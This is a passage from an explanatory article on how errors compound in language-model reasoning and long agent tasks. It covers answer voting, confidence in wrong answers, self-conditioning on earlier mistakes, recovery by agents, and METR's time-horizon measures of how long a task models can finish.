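where $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With the first row of the results above, the threshold would be about 25%, which suggests that the method could rescue many losing votes. But the two rates aren't free to take any values. If the cut comes after a fixed number of tokens and the settings stay the same, the old and new answers are two equivalent draws from the same prefix. Changes from right to wrong are then as common as changes from wrong to right. These cancel, so the answer with more original votes also has more repeated ones, and the weighted vote has the same winner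 as the plain vote.

The experiments cut each trace at a point that depended on its length, which can upset this balance, and most questions had more than one possible wrong answer. The gains probably come mostly from questions where the wrong answers vary. A user should therefore treat a recurring answer as evidence that the rest of the trace is stable, and test the opening separately by rewording the question or starting new traces.

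Like the tests with planted errors, the method needs access to the trace, so users of many closed models can compare only final answers.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A model's stated or calculated confidence takes less compute to obtain than a new continuation, but it has a similar weakness. Ballon and colleagues made models answer after each tenth of a trace and recorded the probability of the chosen answer. This probability rose as the trace grew, for wrong answers as well as right ones. The difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro.

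A model can be confident in a wrong answer when that answer follows from something already in the trace. It calculates its confidence from text that contains the error, and a longer argument for a wrong answer can raise the probability the model assigns to it. High confidence then shows that the answer fits the trace, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a check that doesn't use the trace.

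A model can even be more confident in a wrong trace than in a right one. Iwase and colleagues tested Ministral3-14B with two confidence measures based on token probabilities and one in which the model judged whether its own answer was true. On all four benchmarks, each measure ranked a right trace above a wrong one for the same question less than half the time. Results were better for other models, so a confidence measure is worth checking on questions with known answers before using it.

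Trace length is another signal that is easy to measure. Ballon and colleagues found that answers with shorter traces were more often correct, but they couldn't control for the difficulty of the questions. An unusually long trace may still be a useful sign that a question is hard for the model, though cutting the trace short wouldn't make the question easier.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

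In longer tasks, a model's context often includes its own earlier answers, right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of this using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, most of the tested models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

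To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, so the length of the conversation was not the only cause. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that the model continues the pattern of wrong answers in its context.

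Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts with a new trace. The new traces did not refer back to the earlier answers.

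This result doesn't contradict the prefix dominance trap. The errors in this experiment were in finished answers from earlier turns, while the trap concerns errors in the trace the model is still writing. The main accuracy measure also counts a turn as correct if the model correctly adds the new number to a wrong total, so it measures whether old errors cause new ones, not whether the model repairs the old ones.

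Sinha and colleagues found that removing old text helped models that answered without reasoning. Gemma3-12B, for example, stayed accurate for longer when they kept only the most recent turns. This works because the task needs only the latest total, but it could remove essential information in other tasks. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma3 models at first but used up their context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Voting over short answers helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as written reasoning would have.

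*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. It proposes an error rate that grows with the number of steps, $d$:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error rate, $\gamma$ controls how fast it grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can make good use of what it has written. The paper puts $L_{\text{eff}}$ in the hundreds at most.

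A growing error rate makes it risky to predict results on long tasks from results on short ones. Suppose one model has a constant error rate of 1% per step, while a second model's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% over 100 steps. Both complete 100 steps about 37% of the time. If the same trends continue to step 200, the first completes the task 13% of the time and the second 5%.

### Recovery in longer tasks

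An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files or clicking buttons, and reading the results. A wrong assumption can affect its later actions, much as a poor opening affects the rest of a trace. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that assume the wrong working directory or misjudge their progress and never check. Each later action may be reasonable given the assumption, but the agent still moves away from its goal.

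Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These estimates are judgments about why the agents failed, made without matching runs with the earlier errors removed. An agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own history, or it may have no better plan.

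*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested planning in structured environments where the results of actions were predictable. Agents that chose each action by its immediate merit tended to go wrong early and rarely recovered. Agents that compared the likely results of whole sequences of actions stayed on course longer, and they could recover wherever their first error occurred. So an early mistake needn't decide the outcome if the method for choosing later actions can find a way to recover.

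Feedback from outside the model can do the same. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agent runs of 20 to 200 steps in which people had marked the first mistake. Reasoning and planning errors most often caused runs to fail. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer through its screen noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback. Current models also could not reliably locate the mistake that started a failure, so asking another model to review a long run is not a dependable substitute for a test that the work has to pass.

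A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at correcting its mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, which was right 94% of the time, corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that strong models' remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct by self-checking. The strongest model was still far more reliable overall. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers would still be wrong after correction, compared with 5% of the strongest model's.

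### How long a task models can finish

Models have completed much longer tasks despite these faults. In a harder version of the running-total test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 handled no more than six words without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never recovered from an error, its result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps.

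Adding numbers needs no judgment, so broader tasks give better evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months for the horizon, but growth since 2024 has been faster.

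A 50% horizon is a poor guide for anyone who needs dependable answers. If errors occur at a constant rate, the length that a model completes 80% of the time is

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32$$

times the length it completes half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. These are results of the formula, not measurements.

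Shared causes of error can widen the gap between the task lengths a model completes 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.2% per step on half of its tasks and 2% on the other half. It completes 90 steps about half the time but only 22 steps about 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.24. An error rate that rises during the task increases this ratio, because more of the failures come late. A user who needs 80% or 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on tasks of the intended kind and length, since the published 50% figure doesn't determine it.
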